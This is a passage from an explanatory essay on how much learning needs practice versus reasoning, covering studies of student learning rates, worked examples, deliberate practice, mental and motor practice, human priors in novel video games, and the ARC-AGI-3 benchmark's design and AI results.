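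Learners can also spend the time thinking about each attempt instead of making more of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection prompts can slow down learning, CMU study shows* describes a 2026 study that tested this. People who spent more time reflecting did not learn more and sometimes learned less. Perhaps a beginner has too little to reflect on, or perhaps the reflection replaced useful practice.

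### What one more attempt is worth

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 27 datasets containing about 1.3 million recorded interactions. They came from over 6,000 students of mathematics, science and languages, from elementary school to college. After the usual lectures and reading, but before practice, students got only about 65% of the answers right. They needed about seven practice opportunities on each small piece of knowledge to reach 80%, which the researchers counted as mastery.

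Their statistical model works with odds. A student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1. In a simplified form, if p is the chance of a correct answer after n practice opportunities, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = starting level + rate × n.

The typical learning rate was about 0.1 log-odds per practice opportunity, which near the start adds roughly 2.5 percentage points each time. Going from 65% to 80% correct raises the log-odds by 0.77, so it takes seven or eight opportunities.

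Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. The stronger half began at about 75% and the weaker half at about 55%, a gap of 0.9 on this scale. Students improved by 0.1 per opportunity, so the stronger half started about nine opportunities ahead. This matches the paper's figures as given by Young (2024), in which strong starters needed about 4 opportunities to reach mastery and weak starters needed more than 13.

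Others have found much the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, used records from over 15,000 students of a mathematics program sold by their employer, Carnegie Learning. Rates varied most in a topic on quadrilaterals, where the middle half of the students fell within a range of about 0.12 around an average of 0.45. If the range is symmetrical, a student at the 75th percentile learned about 1.3 times as fast as one at the 25th. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that college chemistry students with weak mathematics started lower but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

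Justin Skycak, who works for the online mathematics company Math Academy, objects to the word "astonishing". In *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, he points out that the 2023 results put the 75th-percentile student's rate at 1.5 times that of the 25th, or twice as high when measured in log-odds, as in the formula above. That difference would add up over years of study. In *Critique of Paper*, he also argues that the rate leaves out what students learn from the lecture. One student may learn a lot from it and another almost nothing, but the model will still give them the same rate if they improve equally fast afterwards. The first student's quick learning will look like a higher starting level.

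This second objection seems right. The students were not tested before the lecture, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 65% came from the lecture and how much they already knew. The study still shows that the usual explanations were rarely enough for these students.

This kind of model may also make learners look more alike than they are when their records are short. If a student has made only a few attempts, the model pulls her estimated rate towards the average, because there is little evidence that she differs. Simpson and colleagues say that the original researchers checked whether this pull was excessive, but Lee, Lichand and colleagues (2026), in *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited*, have reopened the matter by examining how the estimates change with the length of the practice sequence.

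### Solving first or being shown first

All these students practised on questions that an expert had chosen and answered. Educational psychologists have argued for decades about how well students learn with less help. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that beginners learn badly when they have to discover the essential ideas themselves. Their explanation is that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. A beginner searching for a way to solve 3(x + 2) = 21 uses most of that capacity on the search, so she may find x = 5 without noticing which method worked. If she studies a worked example instead, she can give the method her full attention.

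Experiments mostly support explicit teaching for beginners. *A meta-analysis of the worked examples effect on mathematics performance* (Barbieri and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average effect size of 0.48 in favour of worked examples. An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri and colleagues, 2011), separated discovery with help from discovery without it. Explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery by an effect size of 0.38, but when learners got help such as feedback or prompts to explain their thinking, discovery beat other kinds of instruction by 0.30.

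The main challenge comes from Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure". In a typical experiment, students try to invent a measure of how consistent a footballer's scoring is before being taught about standard deviation. They usually fail, and the teacher then compares their attempts with the standard formula. Another group gets the lesson first, then the problems. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies of this kind and found an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for solving first, enough to put the average student above 64% of the other group. Their correction for unpublished studies raised the figure to 0.87, but such corrections usually lower an estimate, so the smaller figure is probably more reliable.

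The failed attempts seem to make the explanation more useful, perhaps because students have found out what their own ideas lack. The experiments do not show that trial and error can replace the explanation, because both groups hear it.

In *Let's talk evidence* (2023), Ton de Jong and colleagues argued for combining guided inquiry with direct instruction. They thought that inquiry often gives students a better grasp of concepts, but that direct instruction is appropriate when students lack the knowledge they need to begin. Sweller and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the evidence for inquiry comes from comparisons in which several things changed at once, and that beginners should get explicit instruction first. By then, the two sides disagreed mainly about order and timing, and neither recommended leaving beginners alone with a problem.

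Differences in what learners already know may explain much of the remaining conflict. A worked example saves a beginner a long search, but someone who already has a method has to read through steps she doesn't need. Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a meta-analysis of studies that compared more and less help for learners at different levels. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by about 0.5, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4. Sinha and Kapur's results partly fit this pattern, because children in the second to fifth grades did better with instruction first.

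*Conditions for Effective Learning Without Upfront Instruction* reports two randomised experiments with 597 people. Practice beat a lecture for remembering facts, even when the feedback gave only the right answer. To apply the ideas to new problems, learners needed feedback that explained why an answer was right. They also needed enough prior knowledge to make use of that feedback, which a complete beginner lacks.

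### Choosing what to test

In some experiments, people have had to work out for themselves what causes what, sometimes by watching and sometimes by intervening. Steyvers and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, showed people imaginary aliens who could read one another's minds. Participants had to work out who was reading whom from the words the aliens were thinking. They did somewhat better than chance by watching, and improved substantially once they could put a word into one alien's head and see whose thoughts changed.

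Lagnado and Sloman (2004) found the same in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*. In one of their cover stories, temperature, pressure and the launch of a rocket formed a causal chain, and people identified the chain more often when they could set the variables themselves. Intervening can provide information that watching cannot, but people who intervened still did better when the researchers removed this difference. The reason seems to be timing, since somebody who has just turned up the temperature can assume that whatever changes next is probably a result.

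Sobel and Kushnir (2006), in *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions*, showed some people the interventions that another participant had chosen, together with the results. These observers learned less than the person who had made the choices, even though they saw the same data. People who had to carry out prescribed interventions also did worse than those who chose freely, so physically carrying out the interventions does not explain the advantage.

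Choosing your own tests probably helps because people choose tests to settle whatever is puzzling them at that moment. A cook who suspects the oven changes only the temperature. Her friend, who suspects the flour, sees the same cake come out but still doesn't know whether the flour was at fault. Sobel and Kushnir found that watching worked better when the sequence of tests made the chooser's reasoning easier to follow. A demonstrator who says what she is testing may therefore give watchers much of the benefit of choosing for themselves.

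However, people do not always choose good tests. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015), in *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, asked people to decide between two possible causal diagrams. Many changed the variable that had the most effects in one of the diagrams, even when changing another would have distinguished the two better. This strategy requires little planning and produces many effects, but much of the result may be equally likely under both diagrams. Someone watching a teacher who chooses better tests could therefore learn faster than someone who uses this strategy.

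### Deliberate practice

The studies described so far lasted from a few minutes to a few months, but becoming an expert takes years. For *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues Krampe and Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone since childhood. By the age of 18, the best students had averaged about 7,400 hours, the good ones about 5,300 and the future music teachers about 3,400. The researchers concluded that differences in performance, even among elite performers, are largely explained by how much people have practised.

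They used *deliberate practice* to mean working on a particular weakness, usually with exercises that a teacher has designed, getting feedback and trying again. A violinist does this when she repeats two difficult bars until the intonation is right, but not when she plays through her favourite pieces. The teacher therefore does much of the reasoning about what to try next.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies and found a much smaller role for practice.

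| Field | Share of variance in performance that practice explained |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

A correction in 2018 changed these figures by only one or two percentage points. Variance measures how much people differ, so 21% is the share of the differences between musicians that practice explains, not the share of a musician's skill that comes from practice. If every violinist in a study had practised for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could have played without it. The low figure for professions is also hard to interpret, because few jobs have a good measure of performance or a clear boundary between practice and work.

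Ericsson replied that many of the studies in the meta-analysis had counted activities that did not meet his definition, such as group training or attending lessons. He and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies that did meet it in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019). They put the share at 29%, or 61% after correcting for errors in measuring practice and performance. The larger figure depends heavily on that correction, because people are trying to remember how much they practised ten or fifteen years ago.

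His objection to loose definitions is reasonable, but it does not fully defend the original claim. When Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, although both groups had practised more than the least accomplished. All these studies are also correlational, as none assigned learners at random to different amounts of practice. A child who improves quickly may enjoy practising more and get a better teacher, so her progress may cause some of the extra hours.

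## Movement skills: instruction, mental practice and physical practice

A violin teacher can tell a student that her third finger is flat, but the student has to find the right position by shifting the finger, listening and shifting it again. Reasoning seems to have less to offer in movement than in any other kind of skill, and darts is a good example of why.

The ring on a dartboard that triples a score is 8 mm wide, and the player throws from 2.37 metres away. To hit it reliably, she must get the launch angle right to within about a tenth of a degree. A dart travelling at 6 metres per second is in the air for about 0.4 seconds and drops about 76 cm below the line of her throw. If she throws 1% faster, it drops 1.5 cm less and misses the ring.

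She could work all this out with school physics, but that would only give her a speed and an angle. To throw the dart that way, she has to send the right commands to many muscles at once, and nobody can put those commands into words. The commands also change with the weight of the dart and how tired she is.

A thrower needs more than a tenth of a second to adjust her arm in response to what she sees. The last part of a throw takes about that long, so she has to get it right in advance. Her nerves and muscles are also noisy, so the same intention produces a slightly different throw each time. Like the basketball player with her new grip, she needs many attempts to find out whether her aim is off.

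### Practising in the head

Mental practice means imagining a movement without making it, as when the learner driver lay in bed and imagined driving through a roundabout. If a darts player is wrong about how her arm behaves, imagining more throws will not correct the mistake.

Mental practice helps people learn movement skills, though less than physical practice does. An early meta-analysis of 60 studies, *The Effects of Mental Practice on Motor Skill Learning and Performance* (Feltz and Landers, 1983), found an average effect size of 0.48, mostly relative to no practice. The best-known meta-analysis, by Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994), found effect sizes of 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice, according to *The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning*. On these figures, imagining a movement gives about two thirds of the benefit of making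 it.

Later work suggests that the benefit is smaller. In *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1994 analysis with 37 studies published between 1995 and 2018. After checking for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print mainly positive results), they found a correlation of 0.131 between mental practice and performance. For groups of equal size, this corresponds to an effect size of about 0.26 (using 2r/√(1 − r²)), half the 1994 figure. An effect of that size would put the average person who practised mentally above about 60% of those who did not. *The effects of imagery interventions in sports*, another meta-analysis, reports a larger effect, 0.43, but it also counts effects on motivation and other outcomes besides performance.

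*Práctica mental, física o combinada en el desempeño y aprendizaje motor* (Jiménez Díaz, Morera-Castro and colleagues, 2022) instead measured how much each group improved between the start and end of practice. It covered 24 studies with 1,336 participants. People improved by 1.75 standard deviations with physical practice, 0.80 with mental practice and 0.18 with neither. After the 0.18 is subtracted from both, the improvement from mental practice is about 40% of that from physical practice. This figure is rough because the improvement from physical practice could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5 standard deviations.

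People who combined the two kinds of practice improved by 1.78, almost the same as with physical practice alone. If imagined throws replaced some of the real ones, they were good substitutes, but if people did them on top of the usual number, they added almost nothing. One experiment that Jiménez Díaz and colleagues describe favours substitution, since young adults gained more when 75% of their practice was mental than when 50% was.

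How well mental practice works depends on the type of task. *What is Learned in Mental Practice of Motor Skills* describes an experiment with two tasks, one requiring little skilled movement and the other a lot. Some people made 12 real attempts. Others made one real attempt, nine imagined ones and then two more real ones, and a third group rested instead of imagining. On the task with little skilled movement, people who imagined did as well as those who made all 12 real attempts. On the other task, they did no better than those who rested.

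This fits the distinction between missing computation and missing facts. Someone learning a dance can rehearse the steps in bed, because she already knows their order and only needs to recall it faster, but she cannot discover there that she leans too far to the left. Feltz and Landers found larger effects of mental practice for tasks with a large mental component than for those that depended on movement or strength. The averages that Toth and colleagues reported also varied with the measure of performance. *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* lists their correlations as 0.06 for distance, 0.11 for time and 0.31 for other measures.

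Earlier physical experience probably matters too, because people need it to draw on when they imagine a movement. Jiménez Díaz and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment in which university students who were new to a task did better if their practice included real attempts, whether before or after the imagined ones. The evidence is mixed, though, since nine- and ten-year-olds in another study in their review learned a throwing task better by mental practice than by physical practice.

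### An instruction that works at once and then fails

Instruction can save more trials than mental practice. In a 2006 experiment, Mazzoni and Krakauer gave people an instruction that completely solved a movement problem, then observed them as they continued practising (*An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*).

The 18 participants moved a cursor on a screen by turning one wrist. Eight targets surrounded the starting point, 45° apart, like the main points of a compass. After some ordinary practice, the researchers secretly rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise, so a movement north sent the cursor north-west. People in the strategy group made two attempts and missed by about 45° both times.

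The researchers then explained the rotation to the participants and told them to counter it by aiming at the north-east target to hit the north one. The participants' errors immediately fell to nearly zero.

But as they continued, they began to miss again. The cursor drifted from the target they wanted to hit towards the one they were aiming at. They were getting worse even though they were following the instruction. This frustrated all of them, and none could explain it.

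Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation is that the brain predicts where the cursor will go and adjusts later movements when the prediction is wrong. A person who aims north-east to hit the north target expects the cursor to go north-east. It goes north, as she wants, but her prediction is still off by 45°. Her brain therefore turns her hand further clockwise on later movements, and the cursor starts to miss the target.

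To check this, the researchers told people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target with the rotation still on. The error was 19° instead of 45°, so people had adapted to more than half of the rotation without knowing it. When the researchers switched the rotation off, people missed in the opposite direction for some time, which is called an *aftereffect*. In a separate test, the same people aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation. They could stop within one movement and had no aftereffect, so the strategy had not caused the aftereffect that followed the rotation.

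A comparison group got the rotation without the explanation. Over the first 24 movements, the speed of their unconscious adaptation did not differ significantly from the strategy group's. Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that adaptation does not depend on conscious strategy. But with so few people, they could have missed a moderate difference, and the groups did diverge later, with the comparison group learning about 70% of the rotation by the end and the strategy group 42%.

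The instruction's failure was also temporary. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) kept people practising for longer. After about 100 attempts, the drift reversed, and eventually the cursor hit the target again. People had apparently noticed that they were missing and changed where they aimed. The drift also depends on having a visible landmark to aim at. Without one, people can keep using the strategy and adapt less. So an instruction can go wrong as the body adapts, but the learner can correct it if she pays attention to the results.

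### Measuring what people know and what their hands do

Mazzoni and Krakauer had to infer the unconscious part from the errors. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, used a more direct method and asked people where they were aiming. They put a ring of 63 numbered marks around the target, and before every reach the participant called out the number she would aim at. Nobody told her about the rotation, which was again 45°.

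If a participant said she was aiming 20° clockwise of the target and her hand went 45° clockwise, 20° was attributed to conscious aiming and the other 25° to unconscious adaptation. People tried large changes of aim at first and smaller ones later, much as someone would when testing ideas, while adaptation grew slowly and steadily. After 320 reaches, adaptation had reached about 26° in people who saw only where the cursor ended up and about 34° in people who saw it throughout the movement, and conscious aiming made up the rest.

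Taylor and colleagues also tested people who did not have to report their aim. When told to aim straight at the target, these people also had aftereffects well below 45°, so they too had probably been working out where to aim. These results suggest that ordinary trial and error can be partly conscious, though researchers had often treated this sort of learning as wholly unconscious.

Reasoning seems to account for the fast part of learning even when practice continues for days. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people on five consecutive days, and unconscious adaptation still levelled off before it cancelled the rotation. People usually learn a rotation faster the second time they meet it. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* attributes all of that gain to conscious aiming,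 because unconscious adaptation was smaller the second time.

However, conscious knowledge does not turn into adaptation. In *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning* (Wang, Bao and Tays, 2019), people practised reaching towards imaginary targets with a normal cursor, then reached with the cursor's movement rotated by 30°. The practice helped only after the researchers told them that the same strategy would work. They then started better but still had to adapt gradually.

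The main objection to the 2014 method is that its subtraction assumes the conscious and unconscious parts of learning add up. *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add* (’t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in several ways and found that they do not, so the 26° and 34° are less certain than they look. In Taylor and colleagues' own data, a second measure of adaptation, the aftereffect, also correlated only 0.36 across individuals with the measure they got by subtraction. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* proposes that both kinds of learning respond to missing the target. On that theory, a good strategy removes some of the errors that drive adaptation, so the two partly replace each other.

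These experiments also provide only limited evidence about learning something new. The participants could already point, and one sentence was enough to describe what had changed. Nobody can teach a beginner to juggle with a single sentence like "aim 45° to the right".

### The kitten that was carried

Adults in rotation experiments have had decades to learn how their movements change what they see. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on how the connection between movement and vision first develops.

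Researchers raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness and pulled a basket carrying the other. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten saw them change as a result of its own steps.

When the experimenters later lowered the kittens towards a surface, the ones that had walked put out their paws. These kittens also avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. Their partners did neither reliably. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to see the results of its own movements to learn to guide them by sight.

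Damage to the eyes or muscles is an unlikely alternative explanation for the carried kittens' results, because their eyes responded normally to light, they put out their paws normally when they felt a surface, and they recovered after about two days of moving around freely in the light. A better alternative is that they had less reason to pay attention, since nothing they saw called for action. They could also move their legs inside the basket and may have learned that doing so had no effect on what they saw, which would mean they had received misleading practice rather than none.

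Even if Held and Hein were right, an adult watching a tennis coach is in a very different position from a carried kitten raised in the dark. Unlike the kitten, she already knows roughly how to make her arm do what she sees the coach's arm doing.

### H.M. and the star in the mirror

The patient known as H.M. seems to have learned a skill through practice without any remembered knowledge of it, the reverse of reasoning without practice. Surgeons had removed parts of both temporal lobes of his brain to treat severe epilepsy, and afterwards he forgot new events almost as soon as they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand only in a mirror, which makes the pencil appear to go the wrong way. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember seeing the task before.

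Neuroscientists usually take this as evidence that the brain stores movement skills separately from facts and events. Many have also concluded that skill does not depend on knowing facts at all.

The philosopher Jason Stanley and Krakauer, who also worked on the rotation experiments, dispute the further conclusion in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013). They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, so he had them while he was drawing, even though he forgot them afterwards. In a later study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, patients with similar amnesia learned to use unfamiliar tools. Their movements improved from day to day, but only because someone explained each day what the tool was for and how to use it. A tennis player who needed to be told before every match what a racket was would not count as skilled.

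On this view, such patients improve their *motor acuity*, which means they make a chosen movement more smoothly and with less variation. Skill also requires choosing the movement, and Stanley and Krakauer argue that this takes knowledge of facts. For example, a tennis player who sees her opponent standing far back knows that a drop shot could win the point.

It may be too hasty to deny that H.M. learned a skill. If the instructions told him only to trace the star, and not which way to push the pencil, practice had taught him something important that nobody had told him. If having a skill means getting a result reliably, he had part of one, though he needed somebody else to start him off.

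Their argument also depends on a broad idea of knowledge, because they accept that a skilled person may be unable to describe what she knows. One of their examples is a punch-drunk boxer who can say only "this is how you fight a southpaw" while swinging his fists. If that counts as knowing a fact, the claim that skill needs facts is easier to defend, but we learn less from it about what one person can tell another. In *Knowledge and skill*, van Dijk and Bongers (2013) object that the argument still treats knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing, even though it concludes that one depends on the other.

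The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that rules are like training wheels, which an expert has to leave behind. Some evidence supports him, since experts often perform worse when they have to monitor each step of a movement. But a pianist can stop thinking about her fingers and still think about the music. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, sides with Stanley and Krakauer and argues that top athletes continue to use knowledge of facts to improve. Najenson and Fresco (2021), in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, think that both camps still have to explain why movements vary and what practice contributes to knowledge.

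The two contributions are easier to separate in the high jump. In the 1960s, Dick Fosbury began going over the bar backwards, and Stanley and Krakauer use his technique as an example of a new action that starts with knowledge. Other jumpers could get the idea from a short description or a few seconds of film instead of inventing it, but they still had to practice the jump physically.

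## People and AI systems in unfamiliar games

Nobody recorded what Sultan had learned about sticks before Kohler tested him, so it is hard to say how much of his success came from reasoning. A newly invented video game avoids much of this problem. Nobody has played it before, and the computer logs every key press, so researchers can count a player's trials exactly. They can also redraw the screen so that things the player knows from elsewhere, such as what a door key is for, no longer help.

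### Hiding what people know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues stopped players from using this kind of knowledge, one piece at a time. In their game, a small figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, pick up a key and carry it to a door. Players knew to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but nobody told them what they had to do to finish. They finished in 1.8 minutes on average.

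The researchers then made other versions with the same layout and the same shortest route. In most of them, only the look of the screen changed. Each version had 120 new players.

| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
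| Misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. Misleading pictures, which showed spikes as ice creams and the door as a monster, slowed people down more than having no pictures. These players were in the same position as the basketball player whose coach had convinced her of the wrong thing.

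The decoys hurt players' performance even more. A player who sees five blocks on an otherwise empty screen has five places to investigate, even if she has no idea what the blocks are. When blocks cover every platform, she doesn't know where to start. Knowing to investigate things that stand out therefore seems to matter more in this game than knowing about keys and spikes.

With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random. The researchers had raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, but many people still gave up, so the average of 20 minutes may make the group as a whole look faster than it was. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the level. They still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the figure left. When the pictures were left unchanged, turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes.

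A confusing screen might slow down any learner, with or without prior knowledge. To check this, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning program on altered versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. The program needed about 4 million actions, and people needed about 3,000. When the researchers redrew the game without meaningful pictures, people needed 6,500 actions and the program still needed about 4 million. People were still about 600 times more efficient, using their remaining prior knowledge.

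Hiding the objects among decoys and disguising the platforms did not significantly slow the program either. It took nearly twice as long only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Its type of neural network treats similar patches of the screen similarly wherever they appear, which amounts to assuming that things that look alike behave alike. The program therefore also started with a little prior knowledge, built in by the people who designed such networks.

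Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with a head start

If such programs are slow because they lack knowledge, then supplying it should make them fast. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with a program called EMPA. It starts out assuming that a game contains objects of various kinds, that objects of one kind behave alike, that some move or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch. It also assumes that a player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out, but it has to discover which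 kind does what.

EMPA generates possible descriptions of the game and favours those that best explain its observations so far. To learn more, it plans routes solely to make two kinds of object touch for the first time. Once it has a likely description, it uses that description to simulate sequences of moves, then plays a promising one. It therefore chooses its real trials by reasoning and makes many simulated trials between them.

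With ten kinds of object, EMPA allows for more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, so identifying one takes roughly 125 bits of information. It includes 14 types of event that can follow a collision. If all were equally likely, seeing one would supply nearly 4 bits. A few dozen well-chosen collisions could therefore be enough in principle, but bumping into the same wall again adds almost no information.

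The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, drawing everything as blocks of a single colour so that the pictures gave no clues about how the games worked. Each player's score was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA scored higher than people on about two thirds of the games, and its score was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90.

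Double DQN, a well-known reinforcement-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In a game about finding a key while avoiding fast-moving creatures, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 actions. Double DQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA touched them only a handful of times.

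EMPA's knowledge was not enough by itself. When Tsividis and colleagues kept its assumptions but replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves, the system failed badly in games where a player has to do several things in the right order before anything good happens.

There is an important catch. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its possible rules came from the same programming language in which the designers had written the games. In the terms of the lock example, somebody had given the thief a list that contained the right code. The researchers leave open how well the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely, and also where people get such assumptions in the first place. (A later section covers programs that learn a world model without this much help.)

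### Games without instructions

Counting actions soon became the basis of a public test for AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, borrowed the idea from Tsividis and colleagues and tried it on a few games in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the best program in the foundation's competition scored 12.58%. That program learned which clicks changed the screen and otherwise searched more or less at random, using about 256,000 actions. Another entry used 278,000 without finishing any game. The foundation concluded that some of its games had been too easy to win by random search.

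The full benchmark came out in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, of which 110 are private so that nobody can practise on them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" but give no rules or objective, so the player has to find out what counts as winning.

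The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, but they are designed for players who know about objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals. This is close to the knowledge EMPA had. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

To prevent players from winning by blind search, the foundation tested the games with programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million actions. It required that these programs never clear a level beyond the first. It also aimed for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

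The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule, so it is true of people as a group. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People succeeded in 145 of those attempts (42%), and in one game only 2 of 14 people finished.

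The score for a level compares the number of actions a player used, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25% of the credit, and one who needs 100 gets 1%. Efficiency beyond 1.15 times the baseline earns nothing extra, so that one lucky shortcut cannot lift a whole game's score. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first, and a player who never reaches it can get at most two thirds of the credit for the game. The foundation stops an AI system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

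At first, the baseline on each level was the second-best person's performance. In April 2026, the foundation switched to the median performance of the people who had completed the level and raised the cap from 1 to 1.15. Under the old rules, one lucky early choice by a strong player could set a standard that nobody could fairly match, and a player who was far ahead on every level but one still finished below 100%. ARC Prize puts the effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. Still, a system that beats the new baseline has done better than a typical successful player, but not necessarily better than the best ones.

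### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best of the first results, in the revised table, was 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. A system that cleared only the first of five levels in every game, at the pace of the human baseline, would score 6.7%, so the models were usually failing the first level, which serves as a tutorial, or wasting many actions on it.

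Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. Both scores are for the 55 private games the foundation uses to test commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. The Standard harness gives the fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what the model can do with the features it normally uses.

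With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its overall score in that run was 98.6%; the 99.9% score came from a run two effort settings lower. Astra's efficiency contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that action efficiency would still separate people from AI systems after the systems began to finish the games. The baseline excludes people who got stuck on a level, so Astra was compared only with people who had completed it.

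Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, rather like algebra. One note gave the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying, which was nothing. Another listed three changes to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms, in the order Astra meant to make them. With the rules and the current position written down like this, a model can plan a whole sequence of moves before making the first.

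In a separate test with a third harness, Astra could also run its own programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one with rules for combat and another that modelled the moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. EMPA worked in much the same way, except that people had written its vocabulary in advance and Astra made up its own.

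### What the action count leaves out

Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning, running a program or trying a thousand moves in a simulator adds nothing to the count. This is a suitable way to measure how few real trials a learner needs, but it makes the comparison with people uneven when a model can run code, because the human testers had neither a computer to simulate the game nor a scratch pad.

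Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. A tester received about $13 per game, plus $5 for completing it, so Astra was roughly twenty times as expensive. Most of the testers' fee paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that powering a brain for one game would take less than a tenth of a cent of electricity.

Scores are far lower when computation is scarce. In the foundation's competition, a system must play a full set of hidden games within nine hours on a single graphics processor, using a model that anyone can download and no internet connection. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 under these rules, up from 1.21 for the winner of the first round. The model it used is also weaker than Astra, so computing power explains only part of the gap.

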